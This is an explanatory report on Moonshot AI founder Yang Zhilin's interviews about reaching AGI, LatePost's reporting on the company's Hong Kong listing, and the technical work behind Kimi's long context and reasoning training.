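# Yang Zhilin's interviews on AGI, and what Cheng Manqi and LatePost published on Moonshot AI

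## Which interviews exist, and what LatePost published

Yang Zhilin (杨植麟) is a Chinese computer scientist who founded Moonshot AI (月之暗面) in Beijing in 2023 and is its chief executive. Moonshot makes the AI assistant Kimi and a family of language models of the same name. Since early 2024, Yang has explained in a handful of long interviews how he expects to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Readers outside China know these interviews mainly through translations and single lines quoted in later profiles.

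### Yang, Moonshot AI and Kimi

Yang was born in Shantou, Guangdong province, in November 1992 and nearly chose the humanities before his high school picked him for its informatics-olympiad programme, according to Caixin Global's *The Rock Music Aficionado Behind China's Moonshot AI* (2026). He entered Tsinghua University in 2011 to study thermodynamics but graduated in computer science in 2015. Tech Buzz China's *YANG Zhilin* (2026) also lists a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 2019, internships at Google Brain and Meta's research laboratory, and a first company, Recurrent AI, which he co-founded in 2016 while still a student. He also had a job offer from Apple, according to a former professor cited in Combs's *Moonshot AI's Zhilin Yang had job offer from Apple, former professor says* (2026), but he returned to China.

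Yang's academic reputation rests largely on two papers from 2019, Transformer-XL and XLNet. The transformer is the neural network design behind most current language models. Early versions processed text in separate blocks and could not use anything that came before the current block. Transformer-XL let the network keep its internal results from the previous block and use them while processing the next one. XLNet trained the model to predict words in many different orders, so that it could use the text on both sides of a gap. ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision* introduces Yang as first author of both papers and as a contributor to Pangu and Wudao, two of China's earliest large models.

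Tech Buzz China dates Moonshot's founding to April 2023, while other accounts say March. The Chinese name means "dark side of the moon", which Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush*, traces to Pink Floyd. Yang owns about 51.8% of the company's domestic entity, according to corporate filings cited by Caixin Global. His interviews are worth reading closely partly because his opinions about where AI is going are also the majority owner's opinions about where Moonshot should go.

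### The vocabulary of the interviews

Most of Yang's interviewers know the field, and he rarely defines his terms. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word. Its context length is the number of tokens it can take into account at once. If a conversation exceeds that limit, the model can no longer use the beginning. Yang's phrase "lossless long context" means that the model can also recall and use every detail of a long text, which is harder than accepting the text as input.

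Training starts with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token of existing text. A scaling law is an observed pattern in how the error in these predictions falls as computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) grow. Developers can then apply fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data for a particular use. They can also apply reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and the training adjusts it towards those that earn a reward. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An agent carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor.

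Two more terms concern competition between companies. Releasing open weights means publishing a model's parameters so that anyone can download and run the model. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

### LatePost, Cheng Manqi and the Hong Kong listing

LatePost (晚点) is a Chinese business news outlet known for exclusives and long interviews with founders, including one with Yan Junjie, who founded Moonshot's rival MiniMax. Cheng Manqi (程曼祺) covers technology for LatePost and hosts its podcast, LateTalk (晚点聊). Telum Media's launch notice, *LatePost rolls out LateTalk*, lists the podcast's planned content as opinion on the internet industry, business profiles, technology and consumption. It also lists another journalist, Honghao Gao, as a co-host.

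A limited search found no interview of Yang by Cheng or LatePost, in print or on the podcast, but one may exist.

LatePost's best-documented report on Moonshot is its story of Wednesday 2 September 2026 that the company had applied confidentially to list its shares in Hong Kong. The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* credits LatePost with the story, and China Money Network's *Moonshot Files Confidential Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) says that LatePost was first. In a confidential filing, the company gives its draft documents to the exchange without publishing them, so outsiders depend on people with inside knowledge. Reuters soon cited one such person for a fundraising target of $3 billion and two others for a valuation of $50 billion, in a report that appeared as DealStreetAsia's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*.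 Moonshot said only that it had no comment and nothing to disclose, according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI to go public in Hong Kong as early as Q4*.

Before the filing, in March 2026, Moonshot was in early talks with China International Capital Corp and Goldman Sachs about a Hong Kong IPO, according to China Daily's *Moonshot is said to consider Hong Kong IPO as AI stocks flourish* (2026). In May it told shareholders that it would dismantle its "red-chip" structure, in which an offshore holding company sits on top of the Chinese business. CnTechPost's *Kimi creator Moonshot revamps corporate structure to prepare for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) cites Beijing's stricter scrutiny of overseas listings as the reason. A week after LatePost's story, reports emerged that Moonshot might also list in Shanghai. Semafor's *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (2026)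 attributes this to the company's need for cash and a queue of applicants in Hong Kong.

The restructuring was still under way in the autumn. *Moonshot AI*, a page by Sacra, which sells research on private companies, cites a Wall Street Journal report of 13 November that Moonshot was winding down its Cayman Islands holding company and moving investors' stakes to the main Chinese entity. Sacra puts the planned listing in the first quarter of 2027.

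LatePost clearly had good sources around Moonshot, but the news they supplied here was about the company's finances. Yang's own account of AGI appears only in other outlets.

### The interviews on record

The most detailed statement of Yang's early views appeared on 21 February 2024 on the account of Overseas Unicorn, a Chinese technology research publication. ChinaTalk names the interviewers as Tianyi, Penny and Guangmi. They talked with Yang for about two hours. That same month, Zhang Xiaojun of Tencent News interviewed him at length about his first year with the company. That interview apparently also became episode 59 of a podcast series. According to its title, the episode covers the year and Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Zhang recorded a second long conversation with Yang in the summer of 2025.

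Yang had less room to elaborate on other occasions. In November 2024, he took questions from a group of outlets at a press briefing. A year later, he and colleagues answered users' questions in writing on Reddit. China Daily's *Moonshot AI founder talks about future plans as Musk praises work* reports his remarks at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing, apparently in March 2026.

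| Date | Interviewer and outlet | Format | Main subjects | English version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2024 | Tianyi, Penny and Guangmi, Overseas Unicorn | Long interview, edited text | Scaling, long context, data, personalisation, rivalry with OpenAI | Yes, by ChinaTalk and one other translator |
| February 2024 | Zhang Xiaojun, Tencent News | Long one-to-one interview, text and podcast | Moonshot's first year, long-term aims, Sora | Yes |
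| November 2024 | Several outlets | Press briefing | Reinforcement learning and reasoning | Yes |
| August 2025 | Zhang Xiaojun, podcast | Long one-to-one interview | The Kimi K2 model, agents | None known |
| November 2025 | Users of Reddit | Online question session, written | Kimi models and their training | English original |
| March 2026 (apparently) | China Daily | Short interview at a conference | Chinese developers' role, new model architectures | English original |

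The formats are not equally good as evidence. In a long interview the questioner can push back, and sometimes did. When Yang presented long context as Moonshot's distinctive strategy, Overseas Unicorn pointed out that OpenAI had some long-context capability too. Yang did not dispute this, but replied that the difference was that OpenAI had not treated a user's history with the model as a way to personalise it. A press briefing leaves little time for such follow-up questions because other outlets are waiting. In an online session, the people answering also choose which questions to take.

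Two other texts could be mistaken at a glance for interviews with Yang. Liu (2026) is a reported feature about Moonshot for the magazine Renwu (人物). Liu spent 100 hours inside the company, with permission to sit in on meetings and talk to any willing employee. 钛媒体's *对话叶奇意* ("A conversation with Ye Qiyi"), which runs to more than 21,000 characters, has Yang's name in its full headline, but it is an interview with Ye by the programme Silicon Valley 101.

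### Translations and reception

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, published the best-known English version of the Overseas Unicorn interview. Its introduction mentions a recent Kimi release with better mathematics, coding and multimodal reasoning, which is consistent with publication in early 2025. If so, many English readers first read Yang's views about a year after he expressed them, when discussion had already shifted to reasoning models. Another English translation covers that interview, Zhang's first interview and the November briefing.

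The two versions agree on substance but differ in tone. ChinaTalk has Yang crediting an "Asian mindset towards commercialization", while the other translator has him praising "Oriental utilitarianism", which sounds much blunter. ChinaTalk also wrongly glosses FLOPs as operations per second. When Yang gives the size of a training run as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOPs, he means the total number of arithmetic operations, since the argument makes no sense otherwise. Anyone relying on the exact wording of a line should remember that a translator chose it.

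Yang's most widely repeated line is his hope to combine OpenAI's technological idealism with the business philosophy of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. ChinaTalk included it in its introduction, and StartMag's *Zhilin Yang, who is the Chinese drummer and creator of Kimi* still repeated it in 2026. Tech Buzz China instead quotes a remark from a March 2024 text, which seems to come from the conversation with Zhang. In it, Yang contrasts spending a year or two looking for product-market fit (a product that customers demonstrably want) with changing the world over ten to twenty years.

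A third often-quoted line compares AGI to the moon, because we usually see only the lit side. AI Proem's *Moonshot AI's Founder* opens with it, and Tech Buzz China dates it to 7 August 2025, which looks like the date of the newsletter. In another quotation with the same source and date, Yang says that applications like GPT had reached ordinary users "since last year", with 100 million users as the clear signal. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so he probably said this in 2023. A reader who accepted the 2025 date would take a founder's opening pitch for his view after two years of results.

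Chinese listeners took up the technical content more than the slogans, judging by 李 (2025), a Fudan University study of Chinese podcasts. *对话的力量* ("The Power of Dialogue") analyses 31 episodes about Sora and uses episode 59 as a main example of the dispute over whether a video generator simulates the physical world. Yang argued that it does, saying that video models and world simulators share essentially the same objective of compressing information better. The study contrasts his view with that of Li Chongxuan of Renmin University, who objected that such models produce video that looks real without explicitly modelling the laws of physics.

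By 2026, the profiles had shifted their focus to Yang himself. Acento's *Yang Zhilin, aficionado del rock que fundó la empresa china Moonshot AI* is a Spanish version of a Financial Times profile. It introduces him with his nickname, "Yang the genius", and the Kimi K3 model.

### Reading the transcripts as evidence

Moonshot was raising money through most of the period these interviews cover. Tech Buzz China puts its value at around $3.3 billion in late 2024 and $20 billion in May 2026, and by the autumn the reported figure was $50 billion. The interviewers also had ties to investing. Guangmi is Li Guangmi, chief executive of the investment and research firm Shixiang, which publishes Overseas Unicorn. Tencent, whose news service ran Zhang's first interview, is on China Money Network's list of Moonshot's investors. Investors were therefore part of the audience for Yang's answers, though that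 doesn't make the answers insincere. Yang acknowledged this openly when asked whether a model company should tell a story about AGI or about a super-app. He said the story depends on the investors' mindset, and that for Moonshot both were goals in themselves.

The transcripts are good evidence of what Yang was willing to say in public on a given date. They are most useful where he made claims that others could check, as when he told Overseas Unicorn that Moonshot was confident of reaching a model on the scale of 10^26 operations within a year. They also record his reasoning, which readers can check for gaps whatever his motives.

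The interviews are much weaker evidence of what he privately believed, or how strongly. An edited text leaves out hesitations and whatever else the editor cut, and a founder who is recruiting staff and seeking investors has little reason to volunteer his doubts. Kimi came out in October 2023 with room for 200,000 Chinese characters of input, four months before Yang explained to Overseas Unicorn why long context had to come first, so that explanation, taken alone, could be a rationale he built around a product already on the market. Transformer-XL makes this less likely, since he was working on lengthening a model's context four years before Moonshot and Kimi existed.

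## The case for scale and long context

In February 2024, Yang based his case for AGI on the history of the field. He told Overseas Unicorn that in 70 or 80 years of work on AI, only the scaling law had really worked. He told Zhang Xiaojun that the method was next-token prediction plus scaling, and that AGI was the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. When Zhang asked how likely the scaling law was to fail in the end, Yang said, "About 0."

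### What Yang means by scaling

*MoBA* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a Moonshot paper that Yang co-authored, reports scaling curves from five small models of 568 million to 2.1 billion parameters. For ordinary models, the curve is L = 2.622 × C^(−0.063), where L is the prediction error and C is the computing power spent on training. Ten times the computing power therefore lowers the error by about 13.5%, and halving the error would take roughly 60,000 times as much. The second figure extrapolates far beyond the experiments, but it gives an idea of why Yang thought true AGI would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. He expected the scale to grow by another two or three orders of magnitude.

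The curve tracks a model's errors in predicting the next token, so it doesn't show when a model could do an accountant's job. Yang connects the two through compression. He argues that a model can predict data well only if it has found the regularities in it, so good enough compression amounts to explaining whatever can be explained.

Yang said that an architecture worth scaling must improve as computing power grows and must be general. BERT, the most popular language model of 2019, improved with more computing power but was not general, because no amount of scaling would enable it to write an article. Yang dismissed most clever refinements as "detailed woodcarving" and thought a new algorithm was valuable mainly if it made scaling work better.

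The near-zero probability is a weaker claim than it sounds, because Yang counts so much as scaling. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of a model's parameters for each token, changes one curve, and synthetic data changes another. He also expected scaling to cure hallucination, but by scaling "something different". If any input can be the one that scales, it is hard to say what would count as failure. The idea is still useful for choosing research projects, since it favours methods that keep improving with more resources.

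### Three layers and two milestones

Yang divided AGI technology into three layers. The bottom layer is next-token prediction and the scaling law. Every laboratory shares this layer, but OpenAI led in it because it had invested earlier. The two unsolved problems in the middle layer are how to represent the whole world in a single form, as a computer does with 0s and 1s, and the limited supply of data. He pictured AI as a box with a power cord and a data cord, and wanted the next generation to run with the data cord unplugged. The top layer, where he expected companies to differ most, contains long context, multi-step planning, instruction following and agent functions.

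When Zhang asked what came after long context, Yang said his next milestones were the two middle-layer problems: one scalable model for all modalities, such as text, images and video, and AI that keeps improving without human data. He expected both in "two to three years, possibly faster", which means by February 2027.

Moonshot has made visible progress on the first milestone. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) says the company's July 2026 model understands text, images and video within one network. But *Kimi K3*, a summary of the technical report, explains that images still pass through a vision encoder, a separate component that turns them into a form the language model can use. The model is therefore some way short of the single representation Yang described. Progress on the second milestone depends on reinforcement learning and synthetic data.

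### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, doubted that this route could lead to a model of the physical world. On 18 February 2024, days after OpenAI presented Sora, he wrote that modelling the world by generating pixels was wasteful and doomed to failure. He argued that generation works for text because text uses a finite set of symbols, so a model can give each possible next symbol a probability. A video frame has vastly more possible continuations, and LeCun considered that uncertainty intractable.

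When Zhang raised this, Yang argued in terms of compression and saw no fundamental difference between a video model and a language model. He said that video compresses the world itself, while text compresses human behaviour, which has already passed through a brain, and that a system would probably need both. He also thought a model that couldn't generate well probably couldn't compress well. He answered LeCun's wider claim that language models cannot learn real knowledge of the world by saying there was no fundamental bottleneck once the range of possible tokens was large enough.

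This reply defends the objective but barely addresses the resources it requires, which was LeCun's point. Yang had already conceded part of that point when he told Overseas Unicorn that a picture contains more chaos than a text, and that a model should learn the shape of a water glass but leave its colour to probability. A model trained to predict every pixel still has to use capacity on the colour. K3 does not settle the matter, because the video work in Moonshot's announcement consists of editing clips and making animated graphics, neither of which requires predicting raw footage.

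### Why long context came first

Yang told Zhang that Moonshot chose long context as soon as it was founded, in February or March 2023. He gave three reasons, each more ambitious than the last.

In the first argument, Yang treats a large model as a new kind of computer, with the context as its memory. The memory of conventional computers grew by several orders of magnitude over a few decades, and he expected context length to grow similarly.

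Yang called personalisation the core value of an AI product. A company can adapt a model to a user by fine-tuning it, but he thought this might eventually disappear. If a model follows instructions reliably and stays consistent over a long text, the user's whole history, including their preferences and corrections, can remain in its context. Instructions might grow from ten words to a million. His example was OpenAI's GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people customise by writing instructions, without further training.

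The third reason concerns the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens before the model processes it. Its rules are fixed in advance, and Yang doubted that they would extend well to other kinds of data. With a long enough context, a user could instead feed in raw bytes or pixels, up to the entire contents of a hard drive. But raw data takes up more context. For example, an English token covers about four characters, so reading text character by character takes about four times as much.

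Yang placed long context in the top layer of his scheme, among the applications, yet he also said that all problems are long-context problems. The third reason explains why he gave it this wider role. If long context can replace the tokenizer, it also helps solve the middle layer's problem of representation.

Yang supported this argument by describing how context length had grown. Word2vec, a 2013 method that learned the meanings of words from their neighbours, had a context of about 5. Recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and keep a running summary, reached about 20, and an improved version called the LSTM reached several dozen. Transformers reached several thousand, and hundreds of thousands by 2024. He said a context of one billion would solve today's problems.

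The series is suggestive, but its figures measure different things. Word2vec's 5 is a setting chosen for training, the LSTM's figure estimates how far back its memory usefully reached, and the latest figure is a limit on input. Transformers also train far more efficiently on parallel hardware, so length was not their only advantage. Moonshot's scaling experiments offer better support. Lu and colleagues also measured the error on the final stretch of 32,000-token texts, where the model has the most earlier text to draw on. Ten times the computing power cut this error by about 20%, compared with 13.5% in the general test.

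### What a billion tokens would cost

Going from 200,000 tokens to one billion is a 5,000-fold increase, or a little over 12 doublings. The compute required grows much faster than the context length, though 12 doublings sounds manageable for a quantity that Yang thought had its own Moore's law.

In standard attention, the mechanism at the heart of a transformer, each token produces a query, a key and a value, all of them lists of numbers. The model compares the query of the current token with the key of every earlier token. It turns the results into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the values. Since every token goes through this, doubling the length quadruples the comparisons. At 200,000 tokens there are about 40 billion. At one billion tokens there are 10^18, which is 25 million times as many. (Comparing only with earlier tokens halves both figures and leaves the ratio unchanged.)

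Memory is a separate problem, because the model must keep the keys and values of everything it has read. SGLang, an open-source project for running language models, estimates that a million-token request to K3 would take about 105 gigabytes on one GPU, even in a compressed format, if all 93 layers used full attention. The actual design uses full attention in only 24 layers and needs about 27 gigabytes. At a billion tokens, those 24 layers would need about 27,000 gigabytes, around a hundred times the memory of a large data-centre GPU.

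### MoBA and Kimi Linear

Moonshot's first published answer, in February 2025, was Mixture of Block Attention (MoBA). It cuts the context into blocks and averages the keys in each. The model compares a new token's query with these averages and attends only to the highest-scoring blocks, plus the block that contains the token itself. In the main experiment, blocks held 4,096 tokens and each token attended to 12 of them, or under 5% of a million-token context. Qiu, a co-author, points out in the slides *MoBA* that Yang's Transformer-XL was a special case of this method, in which a fixed rule always chose the most recent block.

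Lu and colleagues measured attention up to 6.5 times as fast at one million tokens and 16 times as fast at ten million. In the ten-million-token test, they had each token attend to a fixed share of the context, about one twenty-first. The speedup would therefore level off near 21 times, and the remaining computation would still grow with the square of the context length.

MoBA was nearly as accurate as full attention. On RULER, a set of tests in which a model must find and combine information in a long text, an 8-billion-parameter model with MoBA scored 0.7818 at 128,000 tokens, and an equivalent model with full attention scored 0.7849. But this was an easy test for MoBA, because at that length each token could attend to more than a third of the context, three layers kept full attention throughout, and the model switched back to full attention to write its answers.

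The method is weakest at choosing blocks. If a crucial sentence sits in a block whose average looks irrelevant, the model misses it. Xiao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Mixture of Block Attention*, found that performance depends critically on this choice. They improved it by using smaller blocks and wrote efficient GPU code for them, which the original had lacked. Their version matched full attention.

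Moonshot took a different course in October 2025. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which Yang also co-wrote, replaced full attention in most layers with Kimi Delta Attention. These layers use a fixed-size memory instead of keeping every key and value. They update it with each token, correcting what is stored and letting older content fade at rates the model controls. One layer in four still uses full attention, so the stored keys and values shrink by up to 75%. *Kimi Linear* (2026), a Chinese translation of the report, gives the time to generate one token with a million-token context as 1.84 milliseconds, down from 11.48. The RULER score at 128,000 tokens rose from 81.3 to 84.3.

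Kimi Delta Attention is a form of linear attention, which the MoBA paper had passed over eight months earlier, partly because there was limited evidence that it worked for complex reasoning. It also brings back the running summary used by recurrent networks, which are near the bottom of Yang's series. A fixed-size memory cannot hold every detail of an arbitrarily long text, so any claim to be lossless now depends on the one layer in four that still attends to the whole text.

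In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear. In K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, even the 24 full-attention layers became selective. For each query, a learned indexer picks at most 2,048 earlier positions, about 0.2% of a million-token context. The positions it skips remain available for the next token.

### Length, accuracy and fine-tuning since 2024

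Yang had predicted that context length would grow exponentially. K3 accepts one million tokens. Its Chinese rival DeepSeek was aiming to make that same length cheaper with V4, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. OraCore's *Kimi’s long-context push keeps getting bigger* puts the first Kimi, from late 2023, at 128,000 tokens, so the limit would have doubled three times in less than three years. At that rate, it would reach a billion tokens around 2035. But OraCore also reports a test version for two million characters in March 2024, which converts to slightly more tokens than K3 accepts. Since then, Moonshot has evidently worked on making long inputs cheaper and more useful, with little gain in the maximum.

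Yang told Zhang that a window of millions or billions of tokens means little unless the model can reason over the contents and stay faithful to them. By that standard, "lossless" is still a goal. The MoBA test model had a window of a million tokens and did satisfactorily up to that length on an easier test, which required finding one planted sentence. On RULER, it scored 0.78 out of 1 using only an eighth of the window, and full attention scored hardly any higher. These were 8-billion-parameter models from early 2025, so larger current models may well do better.

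A footnote in Moonshot AI's K3 announcement is harder to reconcile with the idea that everything should stay in context. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, K3 scored 90.4 when it could use the full million tokens. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports the headline score of 91.2, which came from a run that compacted the context whenever it reached 300,000 tokens. The difference is small and could be chance, but keeping everything brought no visible benefit on a task with a lot to remember.

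Fine-tuning has not disappeared, and K3's own training includes a stage of it. Outside Moonshot, Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, has acknowledged that one of its top products was based on Kimi K2.5 (Fortune, 2026), and adapting a model in this way usually involves further training. But Yang's argument was mainly about adapting a model to individual users, and he gave no date. The price of context matters for that purpose. Moonshot charges $3 for a million tokens of new input to K3 but only $0.30 if its servers have already processed and stored them. At the lower rate, a user with a million tokens of history who asked ten questions a day would cost about $1,100 a year in input alone. Yang was right that the cost of a long stored history could fall a great deal, but it is still too high for a free assistant.

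### Scaling and architecture in 2026

On 10 January 2026 Yang spoke at AGI-Next, a conference in Beijing. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) briefly summarizes the talk. He now described progress along two dimensions, long context and token efficiency, which is how much a model learns from each token of training data. Good data is limited, so a model that learns twice as much from each token in effect has twice the data. He credited Muon, an improved rule for adjusting parameters during training, with doubling token efficiency. Another technique, QK-Clip, kept the training of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 stable.

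He also restated the historical argument in a form that is easier to test, saying that Transformers beat LSTMs on long texts, where their error is significantly lower, but not on short ones. This version avoids the mixed measurements of the 2024 series. The summary lists a speed-up of 6 to 10 times for Kimi Linear, while the figure in the paper's abstract is up to 6 times at a million tokens.

In March he told China Daily that structures that work along the time dimension can also work along the depth dimension. He was explaining Attention Residuals, another Moonshot design. In a normal transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, and every earlier layer counts equally. The total grows with depth, so each layer's share shrinks. Moonshot's researchers call this problem dilution, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*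 (2026). Attention Residuals let each layer weight the outputs of earlier layers, much as attention weights earlier tokens. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes a version that saves memory by grouping layers into blocks and storing one sum per block instead of every layer's output. Raschka puts the overhead at about 4% for training and 2% for running the model, in return for a small but consistent improvement.

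All of this is consistent with what Yang said in 2024, when he already valued algorithms for what they add to scaling, but the emphasis has shifted. Moonshot says K3's architecture, training methods and data together give about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2, and Yang told China Daily that much in the standard designs could still be overturned.

His view of the value of tokens is less settled. In 2024 he thought that within 50 years AGI would be as interchangeable as electricity. In January 2026 he said that intelligence is not like electricity, because tokens from different models are not equivalent, and that future models would need more "taste". By March he was predicting that the bottleneck might become the speed of building "token factories", and that tokens could in effect become equivalent to GDP. That prediction assumes that tokens from different models can be added together,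 which is hard to reconcile with his statement two months earlier that they are not equivalent.

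## The turn to reinforcement learning and agents

In February 2024, Yang gave Overseas Unicorn a timeline for AI that keeps improving without human data. He said that in 2025 and 2026, most of a model's computation would go into data it had generated itself. By 2026, a laboratory might spend ten times as much on inference (running the model) as on the training that followed. This inference would produce training data rather than serve users, which is why he said (in translation) that "inference is training". He thought it would also ease the energy shortage, because copies of a model generating data can run in many places.

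The ten-to-one ratio implies that a lot of generated text is discarded. Running a model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, and training on that token takes about six. A laboratory that trained once on everything it generated would therefore use three times as much computation for training as for generation. To use ten times as much for generation as for training, it would have to generate about 30 tokens for every one it kept. If the ratio were measured in money instead, it would have to generate fewer tokens for each one kept, because chips work less efficiently when they produce text one token at a time.

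Yang said this would be easiest in mathematics and code, limited problems for which a company can readily generate data. For general problems, he saw some directions to explore but no complete solution.

### The November 2024 briefing

On 16 November 2024, a year after Kimi's full release, Yang presented the mathematical reasoning model k0-math to outlets including 36Kr and APPSO. GPT-5 had not yet appeared, and people in the industry were asking whether the scaling law had reached its limit. According to KrASIA's translation of 36Kr's account, Yang said that pretraining had room for perhaps another half to one generation of models, and that the leading laboratories would use up that room in 2025. He expected reinforcement learning to come next, and thought that scaling would continue but what was being scaled would change.

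From the first transformers to GPT-4, Yang said, algorithms and data had been good enough, and the task was to add computing power. He attributed the change to a growing shortage of good text. KrASIA's translation puts the internet's total at "tens of terabytes of tokens", which almost certainly should read tens of trillions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reasoning, so people might label 100 examples and leave the rest to the model. But something has to judge whether that reasoning is right, whereas in pretraining the existing text supplies the correct next token. Yang acknowledged that self-generated data places higher demands on the reward model, the program that does the judging.

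The diagnosis also suited Moonshot. Yang doubted that pretraining budgets could keep rising from $1 billion to $10 billion to $100 billion. Reinforcement learning started from a lower base, so he expected that computing power would not be the bottleneck for a long time, and he called this an advantage for his company. Moonshot's interest in the claim is a reason to check it against other laboratories' results, as the 2026 data now allow.

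When a journalist asked about multimodal products, Yang ranked thinking above interaction. A model needs vision and similar abilities to interact at all, but he thought its reasoning sets the upper limit on what it can do. He judged how close a task was to that limit by how hard it would be to find people to label it, so a task that only someone with a PhD can do is closer. He called long text the first step towards the moonshot and deep reasoning the second.

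In Moonshot's own tests, k0-math beat o1-mini and o1-preview, the two OpenAI reasoning models then open to the public, on four sets of mathematics problems. Three came from Chinese entrance examinations for secondary school, university and postgraduate study, and the fourth was MATH, which includes introductory competition questions. On two harder competition sets, OMNI-MATH and AIME, it reached 90% and 83% of o1-mini's best result. (These are ratios between the two models' scores, not the share of problems solved.)

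Yang showed k0-math trying eight or nine approaches to a competition problem, none of which worked, and then combining two or three of them into a solution. The same habit made it overthink easy questions. Asked for 1+1, it checked for a trick, worked through an example with two apples and another with hours, and only then answered 2. Yang hoped a better model would adjust its reasoning to the difficulty of the problem. Until then, Moonshot would probably let users choose the model.

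### How Moonshot trained Kimi k1.5

Moonshot published its method two months later, in January 2025, in *Kimi k1.5*, a technical report on a model for text and images. Moonshot reported that its developers first fine-tuned a pretrained model on about two million ordinary examples. They then used a small set of verified long solutions to teach it to plan, check its steps and try alternatives, before training it with reinforcement learning.

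The model receives a problem with a known answer and writes several chains of thought, each ending in an answer. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. Training then raises the probability of attempts that score above the average for that problem and lowers the probability of the others. Another term in the training objective keeps the new version of the model close to the previous one. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and succeeds twice. The average reward is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from comparing them, which is one reason to start with easier problems, as Moonshot did.

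Moonshot graded code by whether it passed a set of test cases. Math is harder to grade because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as a² − 4 and (a + 2)(a − 2), so Moonshot trained a second model to compare each answer with the reference. It used a version that reasoned before deciding, which was right in 98.5% of spot checks, compared with about 84.4% for a version that only output a score. To avoid rewarding lucky guesses, the developers also excluded multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, along with any problem whose answer a model could guess within eight attempts without reasoning.

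Kimi k1.5 does without tree search, value functions and process reward models, which researchers had expected to need. A tree search explores many branches of a solution and keeps a record of them outside the model. A value function estimates, partway through, how likely the current attempt is to succeed, and a process reward model scores individual steps. Moonshot replaced the search tree with one long text in which the model writes down its attempts, possible errors and corrections. Earlier attempts stay in the context, so the model can use them in later steps.

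The argument against a value function is more surprising. A good value function marks down a wrong step at once, but Moonshot wanted the model to practise noticing its errors and still reaching the right answer. Rewarding only the final answer lets the model learn from the whole attempt, including the mistake and its correction. However, when the answer is wrong, the reward doesn't show which step went wrong, and the report leaves better ways of assigning credit to future work.

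### Paying for shorter answers

The overthinking of k0-math had a natural explanation in this scheme: if only the final answer counts, another check costs the model nothing. During training, k1.5's answers grew much longer as well. Moonshot therefore added a length reward, based on a quantity λ that compares each answer with the others to the same problem:

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

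A correct answer receives λ. A wrong answer receives λ if it is negative and 0 otherwise. For three answers of 2,000, 3,000 and 6,000 tokens, the formula gives these values:

| Length | λ | Length reward if correct | Length reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3,000 tokens | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 6,000 tokens | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Moonshot multiplied this by a weight and added it to the reward for correctness. As long as the weight is below 2, even the longest correct answer gets a higher reward than any wrong one, so the model can't gain by giving up early. The penalty compares only attempts at the same problem, so a hard problem can still take 50,000 tokens if all the attempts need about that many. The penalty slowed learning at first, so the developers introduced it only after an initial phase.

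### Long context as working space

A chain of thought that includes all the failed attempts can become very long. Moonshot let k1.5 use up to 128,000 tokens during reinforcement learning, which would have been impossible without the earlier work on context length. But a group of chips that has finished its short answers may then sit idle until a much longer one is done.

The solution was partial rollouts, which limit the number of tokens generated for each answer per round. If an answer is unfinished when it reaches the limit, the system stores it and continues from there in the next round. Training changes the model slightly between rounds, so several versions may have written parts of the same answer. The system also detects repeated passages and cuts them off early.

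In an experiment with a smaller model, accuracy and answer length rose together over about 150 rounds of training, and length rose faster on the harder tests. This fits Moonshot's claim that longer reasoning improves results, though training could have raised both without one causing the other. In a second experiment comparing two model sizes, the smaller model could match the larger one by writing longer chains of thought, but the larger one generally needed fewer tokens to do equally well. Long context could thus make up for some of the difference in model size, though each answer would cost more.

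When Yang argued for long context in February 2024, he was mostly thinking of what users would put into it, such as documents or years of conversation. In k1.5, the model filled the context with its own reasoning. Long context was useful for reinforcement learning too, although that had not been one of the main reasons Yang gave for pursuing it.

The results were strong for January 2025. According to the report, k1.5 scored 77.5 on AIME 2024, compared with 74.4 for OpenAI's o1, and 96.2 on a set of 500 MATH problems, compared with 94.8. The two models tied at the 94th percentile on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. OpenAI's model scored higher on LiveCodeBench, another coding test, by 67.2 to 62.5, and on MMMU, which has university-level questions about images, by 77.3 to 70.0. Moonshot also used the long-reasoning model to train one that reasons more briefly, which scored 60.8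 on AIME with an average of 3,272 tokens. GPT-4o, which did not reason at length, scored 9.3.

### From reasoning to agents

The AI Corner's *Yang Zhilin's Agent Playbook* quotes a rough English translation of what appears to be Zhang Xiaojun's podcast interview with Yang from the summer of 2025, though it doesn't name the interviewer. The wording may be unreliable, since Anthropic's Claude appears as "Cloud" and the scaling law as "scaling load". The newsletter presents the conversation as new, but the discussion of Kimi K2 fits 2025 better.

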